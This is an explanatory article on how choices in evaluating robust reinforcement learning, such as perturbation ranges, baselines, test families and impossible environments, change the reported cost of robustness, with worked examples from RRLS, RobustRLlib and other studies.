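# How Evaluation Choices Hide or Inflate the Cost of Robustness in Reinforcement Learning Studies

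## What is the cost of robustness in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers usually train agents in simulation, but no simulation matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, a motor weaker or a sensor noisier. Robust reinforcement learning methods prepare an agent for such differences. These methods have a reputation for making agents worse at their task under ordinary conditions, and that loss is the cost of robustness. Published studies disagree about how large the loss is, and even about whether performance falls or improves, partly because they measure different things.

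### The standard and the robust objective

One example of a reinforcement learning task is the simulated walking robot in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024). The robot is two-dimensional, with two legs and seven body parts. Its state is a list of 17 positions and velocities, its action is a set of six joint torques, and its reward grows as it walks forward. A policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, or into probabilities over actions.

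The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the rewards, and a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

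J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over chance events.

The nominal environment, P₀, is the unperturbed one that the designer had in mind. For the walker it has a ground friction of 0.7, a torso mass of 3.53 and a thigh mass of 3.93. Standard training looks for the policy with the highest return there:

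max over π of J(π, P₀)

Robust training starts from an uncertainty set 𝒫, the environments that the policy should withstand. In the hardest version of the walker task, friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0, torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0. The robust objective is the best guarantee over that whole set:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes robust decision-making as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the environment where that policy performs worst. For general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. The problem becomes tractable if the opponent can choose the transitions out of each state independently, but a walking robot's friction violates this condition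 because one coefficient governs every step. Studies of simulated robots therefore approximate the worst case by training against a learned opponent or a random sample of environments and reporting the lowest return on a finite grid of test environments, which may miss the true minimum.

### How researchers train for robustness

Domain randomization is the simplest approach. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other parameters from fixed ranges, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the policy. The policy therefore never learns to rely on one exact friction value. This method maximises the average return over the draws, not the minimum, so environments that are rare, or where no policy can do well, have little influence on the result.

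Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second learner that earns reward when the policy fails. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, RARL, in which the adversary pushes on the walker's feet. The idea is that an error in mass or friction acts on the robot much like an extra force, so a policy that can cope with well-aimed pushes should cope with those errors too. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. The adversary's maximum force determines how pessimistic the training is. At zero force the method reduces to standard training, and too much force can prevent the robot from walking at all. Other methods let the adversary set the masses and friction directly.

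Another kind of adversary corrupts what the policy observes and leaves the robot's physics unchanged. The true state is s, but the policy picks its torques from a slightly altered version of s, with the alteration kept within a fixed limit. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, includes ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training such an adversary. Robustness to false readings is a different property from robustness to changed physics, and the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) covers the two separately. The formulas here apply to both if P stands for the whole environment, including the sensors.

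All of these are additions to a base algorithm, the standard method that does the actual learning. The ones that matter most for robot control are:

- TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), which improves the policy in small steps and limits how far each update can change its behaviour.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which gets a similar effect from a simpler formula that removes the incentive for large changes.
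- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which also reuses stored experience and trains two estimates of future return, trusting the lower one.

M2TD3 is a worst-case variant of TD3. It learns to estimate return from the state, action and physical parameters, then trains the policy on the parameters with the lowest estimated return.

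### Measuring the loss and the gain

Let π_std be the standard policy and π_rob the robust one. Two of the quantities that studies report, or ought to, compare these policies directly:

Nominal cost = J(π_std, P₀) − J(π_rob, P₀)

Worst-case gain = min over P of J(π_rob, P) − min over P of J(π_std, P)

Both minimums run over the same tested environments. The third quantity needs two more ingredients, a distribution D over test environments and a named comparison policy π_cmp:

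Average cost = E over P from D of [ J(π_cmp, P) − J(π_rob, P) ]

Studies need to name the comparison policy because the cost of robustness can change sign depending on that policy. Zouitine and colleagues found that M2TD3 had a higher average return over the uncertainty set than plain TD3 but a lower one than domain randomization in all five tasks. Its average cost was therefore negative relative to TD3 and positive relative to domain randomization.

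If both policies are exact solutions of their own objectives and the uncertainty set includes the nominal environment, neither the nominal cost nor the worst-case gain can be negative. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), which applies robust decision processes to hospital patients, states that no policy beats the nominal optimum in the nominal model or the robust optimum in the worst case. The average cost, however, can be negative.

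A small example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how the quantities differ. There are two environments, N (nominal) and S (shifted), and two actions, n and s. Action n gives a reward of 4 in N and 0 in S, while action s gives 1 in S and 0 in N. The task ends once the agent receives a nonzero reward, and each step without one halves the value of a later reward. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

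| Policy | Return in N | Return in S | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n every time | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| n, then s | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s, then n | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s, then a coin toss between n for good and s for good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best worst-case policy without memory | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If "n, then s" is the standard policy and "s, then n" is the robust one, the nominal cost is 2 and the worst-case gain is 0.5. The average cost is 2 − 2.5q, where q is the share of tests run in the shifted environment S. At equal shares, the robust policy loses 0.75 on average. When S makes up more than 80% of the tests, the robust policy performs better on average, although neither policy has changed. The worst-case gain also depends on which standard policy is used for comparison. Training in N alone gives no reason to prefer "n, then s" over "n every time", and the gain doubles to 1 if "n every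 time" is the standard policy.

Zouitine and colleagues also found that trained robots did better in the worst case but worse on average with RARL than with TD3 in three of five tasks, though on the walker the average loss was smaller than the spread between training runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RARL scored 0.50 above TD3 in the worst case and 0.99 below it on average, where 1 is M2TD3's lead over TD3 on the same measure.

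A robust policy's gain in worst-case return can be anything from trivial to nearly the whole return. In one calculation in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the robust policy raised the worst case only from 85.46 to 86.62. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, with only two possible environments, the standard policy's worst case can be about as bad as an arbitrary policy's. The gain from robustness in that construction grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as does the largest possible return when each step's reward is bounded.

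A study that leaves out nominal return cannot show the nominal cost of robustness. If a policy's return in P₀ were swapped with a different return from another tested environment, its nominal return would change, but its average and minimum over the tests would not. The main results tables in RRLS give worst-case and average scores but no separate return in the reference environment. The headline scores in RobustRLlib are averages over 220 perturbed settings. In that benchmark, Chen and colleagues found robust methods 10.3 points ahead of standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points ahead under the most severe, on a scale where 0 is a reference floor and 100 a reference ceiling. These results are good evidence of a benefit under perturbation, but measuring the nominal cost requires the benchmark's separate nominal tests.

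### Real and apparent cost

Robustness has a real cost when no single policy is best under all conditions, so that even perfect training would have to give something up. In the table above, no policy achieves both 4 in N and 1 in S. In 2006, Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* computed the full set of efficient compromises for a more practical problem, deciding when to replace an ageing machine whose running costs are uncertain. Switching from the plan with the lowest nominal expense to the one with the lowest worst-case expense raised the nominal expense from 16.79 to 18.76 (about 12%) and cut the worst-case expense from 29.28 to 25.68 (about 12%). Training noise played no part in this trade-off because Xu and Mannor solved the problem by linear programming, which is an exact method.

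The cost of robustness can also be real but tiny, so we can infer little about the size of a trade-off from its existence. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which going left is optimal in the nominal model but does much worse after a small change to the transitions. Going right is optimal in the changed model, and in the nominal model it falls short of the optimum by at most an arbitrarily small ε.

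Some losses in nominal return bring no improvement in the worst case. The coin-toss policy in the table has the same worst case as "s, then n", but its nominal return is one unit lower. A method that considers only the worst case could select either. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so every policy counts as "optimal". One action is twice as likely as the other to reach the rewarding state whenever that state can be reached. At the most favourable setting, the paper's equations give a return of 6.2 for always choosing the better action and 4.5 for always choosing the other. The paper proves that, if the uncertainty is independent between states, there is always a worst-case-optimal policy that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does at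 least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Its algorithm finds such a policy with little extra computation.

The real cost of robustness also depends on what kind of policy is allowed. The policy "s, then n" works because the agent remembers that s has just failed. Without memory, the best worst-case policy must randomise the same way at every step, and its nominal return drops from 2 to 0.93. If a study's robust agent has no memory, part of the cost it measures may come from that restriction rather than from robustness.

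An apparent cost comes from the way a study trains or compares its policies. Call a trained policy's shortfall the amount by which its nominal return lies below that of the exact solution it approximates. Then:

measured nominal cost = real nominal cost + robust policy's shortfall − standard policy's shortfall + sampling error

Slow training inflates the measured cost of robustness if the robust policy is evaluated before it finishes learning. On the walker task, Zouitine and colleagues found that RARL leveled off only near the end of five million training steps, while TD3 and domain randomization improved steeply early on, so a study with fewer training steps would have evaluated RARL too early. A weak baseline lowers the measured cost. Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that RARL beat its TRPO baseline on four tasks even with no disturbance. This implies a negative nominal cost, which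 is impossible when both policies are exact solutions. Unless the result was due to chance, the TRPO policies had fallen short of the best nominal return, and RARL had improved ordinary learning as well as, or instead of, robustness.

Several choices in the design of a study decide how much of the real cost its numbers reveal and how much apparent cost they add:

- the perturbation range, in training and in testing;
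- whether the test perturbations belong to the family used in training or are held out;
- the strength of the attacker at test time;
- the baseline, and how much tuning each method receives;
- the summary score, such as a mean, a minimum or a normalised figure;
- the number of seeds, that is, of independent training runs.

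## How does the choice of perturbation range change the reported cost?

A policy trained for robustness usually earns less return than a standard policy near the nominal environment and more return further away. When a study averages over test environments, it combines this loss and gain, and the weight of each depends on the range of perturbations tested. Two research groups could therefore correctly test the same pair of policies over different ranges and disagree about whether robust training lowers average return.

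### Two return curves

Suppose a study multiplies a robot's mass by m, so that m = 1 is the nominal environment, and let d be the distance of m from 1. The returns of the two policies fall in straight lines:

Standard policy: 100 − 200d

Robust policy: 80 − 40d

The standard policy is 20 points better in the nominal environment but loses return five times as fast. The lines cross at d = 0.125, where both policies score 75. If the tests spread m evenly over 1 ± r, the average distance from nominal is r/2 and the largest is r, which gives these scores:

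| Range of m | Average, standard | Average, robust | Average cost | Worst case, standard | Worst case, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ± 0.1 | 90 | 78 | 12 | 80 | 76 |
| 1 ± 0.25 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 1 ± 0.5 | 50 | 70 | −20 | 0 | 60 |

Widening the range from r = 0.1 to r = 0.5 turns the robust policy's average cost of 12 into a gain of 20, even though the policies are the same. Its average cost relative to the standard policy is 20 − 80r, and its worst-case gain is 160r − 20. For any r between 0.125 and 0.25, the robust policy is better in the worst case and worse on average. The nominal cost is 20 in every row because it does not depend on the range once training is over.

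In practice, researchers usually retrain the robust policy for each range, so a new range alters the policy as well as the test. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, introduced M2TD3 and compared it with domain randomization on 19 tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, they made one, two and then three masses uncertain. The scores are averages over ten training runs:

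| Uncertain masses | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torso | 3,840 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
| Torso and one front leg | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Torso and both front legs | 100 | −320 | 2,660 | 3,620 |

M2TD3's average cost relative to domain randomization rises slowly down the table, from 740 to 880 to 960. Its worst-case lead goes from 330 to 2,490 and back to 420. Someone asking whether worst-case training is worth its price on this robot would get a different answer from each row. (The training runs also got longer as the number of parameters grew, from two to four to five million steps, so the range is not the only difference.)

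On Hopper with uncertain friction, M2TD3 scored slightly higher than domain randomization both on average and in the worst case, but the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. On a variant labelled Small Hopper 1, domain randomization scored 480 higher on average and 540 higher in the worst case, even though M2TD3 is designed for the worst case. M2TD3 may have done worse because, as Tanabe and colleagues suggest, optimising a minimum is less stable than optimising an average.

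Sometimes the difference between two methods comes mostly from one end of the range. On a task of balancing a pole of uncertain mass, M2TD3 scored 822 in the worst case and domain randomization scored 318, although their averages were close (966 and 932). The domain-randomized policy did well over most of the range but badly with light poles. A study whose range started at a somewhat heavier pole would probably have found little difference between the methods.

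These results date from 2022, but the ranges have outlived them, because RRLS adopted them in 2024.

### Where the nominal value sits in the range

The two-curve example puts the nominal value in the middle of the range. RRLS often does not. Zouitine and colleagues list a reference value for each uncertain parameter, and dividing the ends of each range by that value shows how lopsided some of the ranges are:

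| Robot and parameter | Reference value | Tested range | Range as a multiple of the reference | Midpoint as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 0.85 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.25 to 10 | 5.1 |
| Ant, front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.25 to 75 | 38 |
| Walker, friction | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.14 to 5.7 | 2.9 |
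| HumanoidStandup, torso mass | 8.32 | 0.1 to 16.0 | 0.01 to 1.9 | 0.97 |

HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot, and HumanoidStandup is a humanoid that has to get up from the floor. HalfCheetah's friction range stops at 3.0 when friction is the only uncertain parameter.

The Hopper's range excludes the reference torso mass, since even the heaviest torso in the tests is 15% lighter than the one the standard policy trained on. SuReLI, the research team behind the RRLS benchmark, credits the ranges to the M2TD3 paper in its code documentation. In that paper, Tanabe and colleagues write that their intervals "mostly included" the default values, so the exclusion is not a misprint in RRLS. Of the 17 sets of mass and friction ranges in RRLS, only the Hopper's two-parameter and three-parameter sets leave out a default value.

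An off-centre range puts a policy trained only at the nominal value at a disadvantage. With the two return curves used earlier and a range of fixed width 0.5, both policies average 75 when m runs from 0.75 to 1.25. If m runs from 1.0 to 1.5, the average distance from nominal doubles, and the standard policy averages 50 while the robust policy averages 70. If m runs from 1.1 to 1.6, which excludes the nominal value as the Hopper's range does, the averages are 30 and 66. Shifting the range alone therefore increases the robust policy's lead from 0 to 36.

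The real effect may be larger, because a robust policy trained on masses from 1.1 to 1.6 would adapt to those masses and no longer perform at its best at 1.0. In the RRLS experiments, TD3 trained only at the reference values, while domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the ranges the benchmark tests. Part of any lead they have over TD3 therefore comes from access to the test ranges during training. Adding a standard policy trained at the midpoint of each range would help separate that advantage from robustness.

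Leaving out the nominal value also removes a lower bound on nominal return. When the uncertainty set contains the nominal environment, a policy's return there is at least its worst-case return over the set. The Hopper's set excludes the nominal mass of 3.53, so a robust policy could do well at every tested mass and fail unnoticed at 3.53.

The spacing of the test values matters as well as the endpoints of the range. Tanabe and colleagues tested ten equally spaced values of each parameter. For HalfCheetah's friction, if the ten values include both ends of the range from 0.1 to 4.0, only one is below the reference value and eight are more than twice the reference. With uniform random draws from the same range, about 8% of the tests would have less friction than the reference. With draws uniform in the logarithm of friction, which make halving and doubling equally likely, the share would be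 about 38%.

Other suites have lopsided settings too. An example in *Robust MuJoCo Tasks*, a documentation page for the robustness benchmark Robust Gymnasium, varies gravity between 9.81 and 19.62, so Earth's normal gravity is the lowest value the robot meets. An off-centre range can be the right choice if deployment will shift conditions in one direction, as when a delivery robot's weight can only increase. But designers sometimes choose settings for their difficulty instead. Google's *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (2020) describes its default parameter changes as "carefully defined to handicap" leading learning methods. Such settings make a good stress test, but they do not indicate how often a robot will meet those conditions.

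### Environments in which no policy can succeed

With all three masses uncertain, both methods' worst-case scores on Ant were close to zero. Either both methods failed in an environment where success was possible, or no policy could have done well there. Which is true cannot be determined from the scores alone, and this matters because environments where no policy can do well distort both testing and training.

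If a quarter of the tests are impossible, every policy scores 0 in them. With the other tests spreading m over 1 ± 0.5 as before, the standard policy's average falls from 50 to 37.5 and the robust policy's from 70 to 52.5, so the robust policy's average gain shrinks from 20 to 15. Its worst case falls from 60 to 0, the same as the standard policy's, so the worst-case gain disappears. Impossible tests also shrink the average cost of robustness, which would fall from 12 to 9 with a range of 1 ± 0.1.

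The effect on training can be worse, because an adversary will look for impossible environments. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary can hide the bowl in an easy cabinet, a harder one or a locked one, and the robot pays a penalty if it tries and fails. When the locked cabinet is an option, the policy with the best worst-case result is never to try. If every bowl in deployment will be in a cabinet that opens, this policy gives up reward for no benefit.

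Their method, FARR, calls an environment feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it, where λ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The adversary may still propose any environment but pays a large penalty for an infeasible one. Nobody has to know in advance which environments those are. Training repeats four steps:

1. Find an equilibrium between the policies and the environments collected so far. This gives a probability for each environment.
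2. Train a new policy on environments drawn with those probabilities.
3. Draw three new environments at random and train a separate evaluator policy on each one. The evaluator's return is an estimate of the best that any policy can achieve there.
4. Score all policies in all environments, replacing the adversary's payoff with the penalty wherever the evaluator fell short of λ.

In the bowl example, the penalty is 500. The adversary then chooses the harder cabinet that opens, and the robot learns always to try.

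Lava World, a small grid surrounded by lava, shows the same problem in a trained agent. The adversary places a goal that the agent cannot see. The agent loses 1 point for each step without reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava loses 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. Lanier and colleagues set λ at −10, which makes every goal in lava infeasible. Under ordinary worst-case training, the adversary learned to put the goal in lava, and the agent learned to jump into the lava at once. The jump makes sense, since 20 steps of fruitless searching would lose more points. Domain randomization produced the same behaviour, because most possible goal positions were in lava. A third alternative, which trains on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, also had a lower worst-case return over the feasible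 goals than FARR.

The other experiments used HalfCheetah, Hopper and the walker, and the adversary controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. To find out which force settings were feasible, the team trained PPO on each of 121 settings with seven seeds, or 847 training runs per robot. They tried three values of the threshold λ on each robot. Ordinary worst-case training failed in every case because the adversary always found forces that the robot could not withstand. Domain randomization did well in some cases, such as Hopper at the highest threshold, and poorly in others. FARR reliably trained policies with a high worst-case return over the feasible settings.

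However, FARR had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method given the λ that defined the test set. Raising the threshold λ also narrows the perturbation range, since it removes harder environments from both training and testing. A researcher who raised λ after seeing the results could remove the environments where a favoured method did badly. A setting counts as infeasible if PPO could not learn it, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no successful policy exists.

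The best-effort policies of Abate and colleagues avoid needless losses without requiring a threshold, but a reported minimum that is zero for every policy still can't distinguish between them. To address that, a study has to show what a specialist trained in each environment can achieve, as the 847 runs did for each robot.

### Testing a few chosen instances

A study can also mislead by testing too little of a range. On the two return curves, the robust policy would appear 4 points behind if tested only at m = 1.1 and 12 points ahead if tested only at m = 1.2.

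*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such choices matter for learning methods in general. It calls a task underspecified if the task's description fits many environments but researchers evaluate on only one or a few. Traffic signal control is its main example, because intersections differ in layout and traffic. The study ran six control methods from an existing benchmark, four that learn and two that do not, on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting each by how often its type occurs. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple fixed-time controller, so lower is better.

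IPPO, a learning method based on PPO, scored 0.84 on the single intersection used for its published result. Over all 164 intersections it scored 1.7, which was the worst of the six methods and worse than the simple controller. The two methods that don't use learning, one of them a tuned timetable for the traffic lights, beat all four that do.

The same thing happened on standard control tasks. On cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, four learning methods all scored a perfect 1.0 in the usual environment, but their scores fell and separated over 576 variants. For a simulated quadcopter flying past obstacles, PPO and TRPO tied on one course and differed by about 0.75 on another, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. Jayawardana and colleagues had checked that every course was solvable, so impossible environments do not explain the gap. They also found that the simplified environments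 researchers often choose tend to give better scores than other environments in the same family.

In these experiments, the team trained a separate policy for each environment, so the results show how well a learning method works on different versions of a task. They do not show how well one policy performs across those versions, and so do not measure the cost of robustness. But the sampling problem is the same for a robust policy, and so are the remedies. One is to weight environments by how common they are, which means choosing the distribution D in the average cost deliberately. RRLS's evenly spaced grid gives equal weight to all its values, however unlikely some are in practice.

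Another remedy is to test a well-chosen sample when testing the whole family is impractical. The team grouped similar intersections with a clustering algorithm, tested one from each group, and gave it the group's total weight. This estimated the overall score better than random sampling did, and it was reasonably accurate with a sample half the size of the family, though that is still a lot of testing.

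They also recommend reporting how scores vary across environments instead of a single average. For one uncertain parameter, the most useful way to do this is to plot return against that parameter, as Tanabe and colleagues do for several tasks. Readers can use such a plot to work out the average cost over any range it covers, including ranges the researchers did not choose.

### Severity levels and measured conditions

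Reporting results at several severities gives some of the same information in less space. RobustRLlib divides its perturbed settings into four levels. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, these levels raise or lower gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% from nominal. Only one factor changes at a time, so even the 40% level is much narrower than most RRLS ranges, and it is centred on the nominal value.

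Across these levels the robust methods' lead roughly halves, from 10.3 points to 5.1, while both groups' scores fall. A wider range would therefore make the robust methods look less useful here, whereas in the two-curve example it favours the robust policy, whose lead grows with distance. The robust methods' training is one likely reason their lead shrinks. For instance, the domain-randomized version of SAC trained only on multipliers from 0.9 to 1.1 on these three robots, so the other levels lie outside its training range. There may also be a floor effect, since a robot that falls over immediately scores about the same whichever method trained it. Either a narrow or a wide range can therefore favour robust methods, and data are needed to determine the direction of the bias.

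The size of the change at each level differs between tasks. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, Chen and colleagues set motor strength to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times nominal at the first three levels and to 2 times nominal at the fourth. The mildest change for the arm is therefore a 60% cut, larger than the most severe change for the walker. The robust methods' lead at each level is an average over all the tasks, so it does not give their lead at any particular percentage change from nominal.

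Percentages chosen for convenience also don't establish which level a real robot would meet. More realistic ranges can be borrowed from systems built for real robots, as RobustRLlib does in two extra tests that combine several perturbations. The Hopper test adapts settings from a humanoid system called OmniH2O and varies the masses of the body parts between 0.81 and 1.17 times nominal. The other test, for an arm that pushes an object, adapts settings from a 2018 study of transfer from simulation to reality and varies the masses of the arm's parts between 0.03 and 32 times nominal. Ranges taken from robotics work can therefore differ greatly, and engineers may choose a wide training range as a precaution, not because they have measured that much variation.

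Logs from the robot itself are better evidence. Chen and colleagues used them for a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Its controller is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They tested the controller in simulation under eight kinds of perturbation, each with its own scale of up to four levels. The hardware logs recorded an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians (about 1.1 degrees), both of which fall at the second level. For these two perturbations, a study that stopped at the first level would have been too lenient, and the third and fourth levels exceed what the logs recorded.

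The second level here is unrelated to the 20% level for the walker, because the scales are separate. This experiment tests one fine-tuned model with no robust alternative, so it doesn't measure a cost of robustness. It does show why the physical size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its severity. At the highest levels tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance.

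A single logged delay is also only one point on the scale. To calculate an average cost for this robot, a study would need the whole distribution of delays, including how often they get much longer than 83 milliseconds. It would also need the returns of a standard and a robust policy at each delay.

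## What is missed when a policy is tested on the kind of perturbation it was trained on?

A policy trained on changes in mass should cope well with changes in mass, but a study that varies only mass does not test whether the policy also copes with a slow motor or a noisy sensor. If robust training has made the policy worse at handling other faults, the results will not show it. The choice of perturbation family can also exaggerate the performance lost to robust training when one comparison policy has trained on the test conditions and the other robust methods have not.

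### Four relations between training and testing

Suppose a robust policy trains on masses between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. A test can relate to that training in four ways:

| Test | Relation to training | Example | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-range | Same family, same range | Mass at 1.05 times nominal | Whether training achieved its own aim |
| Beyond-range | Same family, outside the range | Mass at 1.4 times nominal | How fast return falls if the designers underestimated the variation |
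| Cross-family | A different family | Motors that respond late | Whether the gain is general, and whether training had side effects |
| Combined | Several families at once | Mass at 1.4 times nominal and late motors | Whether separate weaknesses make each other worse |

Whether a test perturbation is familiar depends on how the policy was trained. A torso 5% heavier than nominal is familiar to a policy trained on a range of torso masses that includes it, but it is a different kind of perturbation for a policy trained against false sensor readings. A benchmark that gives every method the same tests can therefore test some methods on more familiar perturbations than others.

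The two return curves from the discussion of ranges show how a side effect can stay hidden. With mass spread over 1 ± 0.5, the standard policy averaged 50 and the robust policy 70. Suppose that late motors, which neither policy has met before, bring the standard policy's return to 60 and the robust policy's to 30. This could happen if the robust policy handles odd masses by correcting hard and fast, which overshoots when the motors lag. If a share w of the tests uses late motors and the rest vary mass, the robust policy's average cost relative to the standard policy is

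30w − 20(1 − w) = 50w − 20

A study that varies only mass finds a gain of 20, while one that splits its tests evenly between mass and another perturbation finds an average loss of 5. The average change is zero when 40% of the tests use the other perturbation.

### How familiar are the tests in RobustRLlib?

Of the 220 perturbed settings behind the headline scores in RobustRLlib, 212 change the physics, through gravity, body dimensions, motor strength, friction or wind. The other 8 tamper with the agent's actions. None adds sensor noise or delay, yet 6 of the 14 robust methods in the comparison target something other than physics, such as false sensor readings.

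DR-SAC, the domain-randomized version of SAC, trains on the same three factors that the tests alter on Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, but only within 10% of their nominal values. Of the 72 test settings for methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, 18 are at the ends of that range and 54 are beyond it, up to 40% from nominal. These settings are a demanding test of extrapolation, but only along factors that DR-SAC trained on. ATLA trains against false readings instead, so all 72 settings test it on a different family of perturbation.

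This gave methods that alter the physics during training only a small advantage. Across their tests, DR-SAC and RARL beat their own base algorithms by an average of 6.6 points (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). Three methods that don't alter the physics beat theirs by 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3), so the intervals overlap heavily. These were ATLA, its extended version ATLA-SA, and RSC, which rewrites stored experience to break misleading correlations. Some of ATLA's gain may come from longer training, since both of its versions ran for about 5 million steps and plain PPO for 2 million. Even so, training on one family of perturbations seems to have helped with another.

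A second set of tests, on Hopper alone, covers each family of perturbation separately, with five settings each of sensor errors, action errors, changed physics and delay. DR-SAC did best under changed physics, its intended target, and also under delayed actions. ATLA-SA did best under sensor errors, its intended target, and also under altered actions. Neither method had trained on the second kind of perturbation. Among offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, the leader changed from one family to the next. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict where it will do best. That wording is a little strong for the two online leaders, because each did win on its own target, though the target did not predict its other win.

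The reason for the extra wins is unclear because ATLA-SA and DR-SAC differ in base algorithm and training length, and ATLA-SA also keeps a memory of the last 100 steps, which could help against many kinds of disturbance. But DR-SAC would have ranked first in a study that tested only changed physics, and ATLA-SA would have ranked first in one that tested only sensor errors, so neither result would justify calling one method more robust in general.

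### Going past the training range

RobustRLlib tests extrapolation more directly on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Three of the five methods compared there train with randomized conditions, while plain PPO and one robust method train only in the nominal environment. Five test conditions go past the randomized ranges, one factor at a time:

| Factor | Training range | Test value |
| --- | --- | --- |
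| Contact friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts, relative to nominal | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Forward shift of the centre of mass | −0.1 to 0.1 m | 0.15 m |
| Torque noise, as a share of the motor limit | 10% | 20% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms |

The humanoid's performance score is the average over these five conditions. Each trained policy also faced 26 other conditions, of which 6 lay inside the ranges, 18 lay on the boundary and 2 were nominal. An average over all 31 would therefore have been a poor measure of extrapolation.

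Each of the five conditions goes past its range at only one point and in one direction, so they include a heavier robot but not a lighter one. None of them varies a factor that was unfamiliar to the policies trained with randomization. An average over several factors can also hide poor performance on one of them. Chen and colleagues report that the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of the episodes in a separate test with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds.

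A policy can keep succeeding at its task outside the training range while violating safety limits, which the success rate alone would not show. In another task, a robot arm opens a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a drawer with twice the normal damping when training stopped at 1.5 times. A domain-randomized version of PPO still opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but it exceeded the limit on strain at the arm's joints in every episode. SPiDR, a method that combines randomization with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the joint limit 84% of the time.

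### When a comparison policy has trained on the test conditions

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) changed the family of perturbations used to train a baseline while keeping the tests fixed. The tasks were to swing up and balance a pole, and to make a two-legged and a four-legged robot walk and run. In each task, the policy had to earn reward while committing at most 100 safety violations in 1,000 steps. The tests changed one physical parameter per robot, such as the length of the pole.

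Their own method, OTP, trains only in the nominal environment. After each step, the simulator records where the robot went. When the algorithm later learns from that record, a small network alters the recorded movement by about 2% on average, in whichever direction lowers the estimated reward or raises the estimated number of violations. OTP never changes the pole's length or any other physical parameter.

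There were two domain randomization baselines. The first drew the tested parameter from the middle half of its test range. For the pole, that meant training on lengths of 0.875 to 1.125 and testing on 0.75 to 1.25. The second randomized a different parameter: the mass of the pole instead of its length, or the friction of the ground instead of the size or density of the robot's torso. The study also included an adversary that replaced the policy's action on a fixed share of training steps. The results are averages over all tasks and test environments:

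| Training method | Reward relative to standard safe training | Share of test cases within the safety limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard safe training | 1.00 | 51% |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 1.14 | 76% |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 1.02 | 55% |
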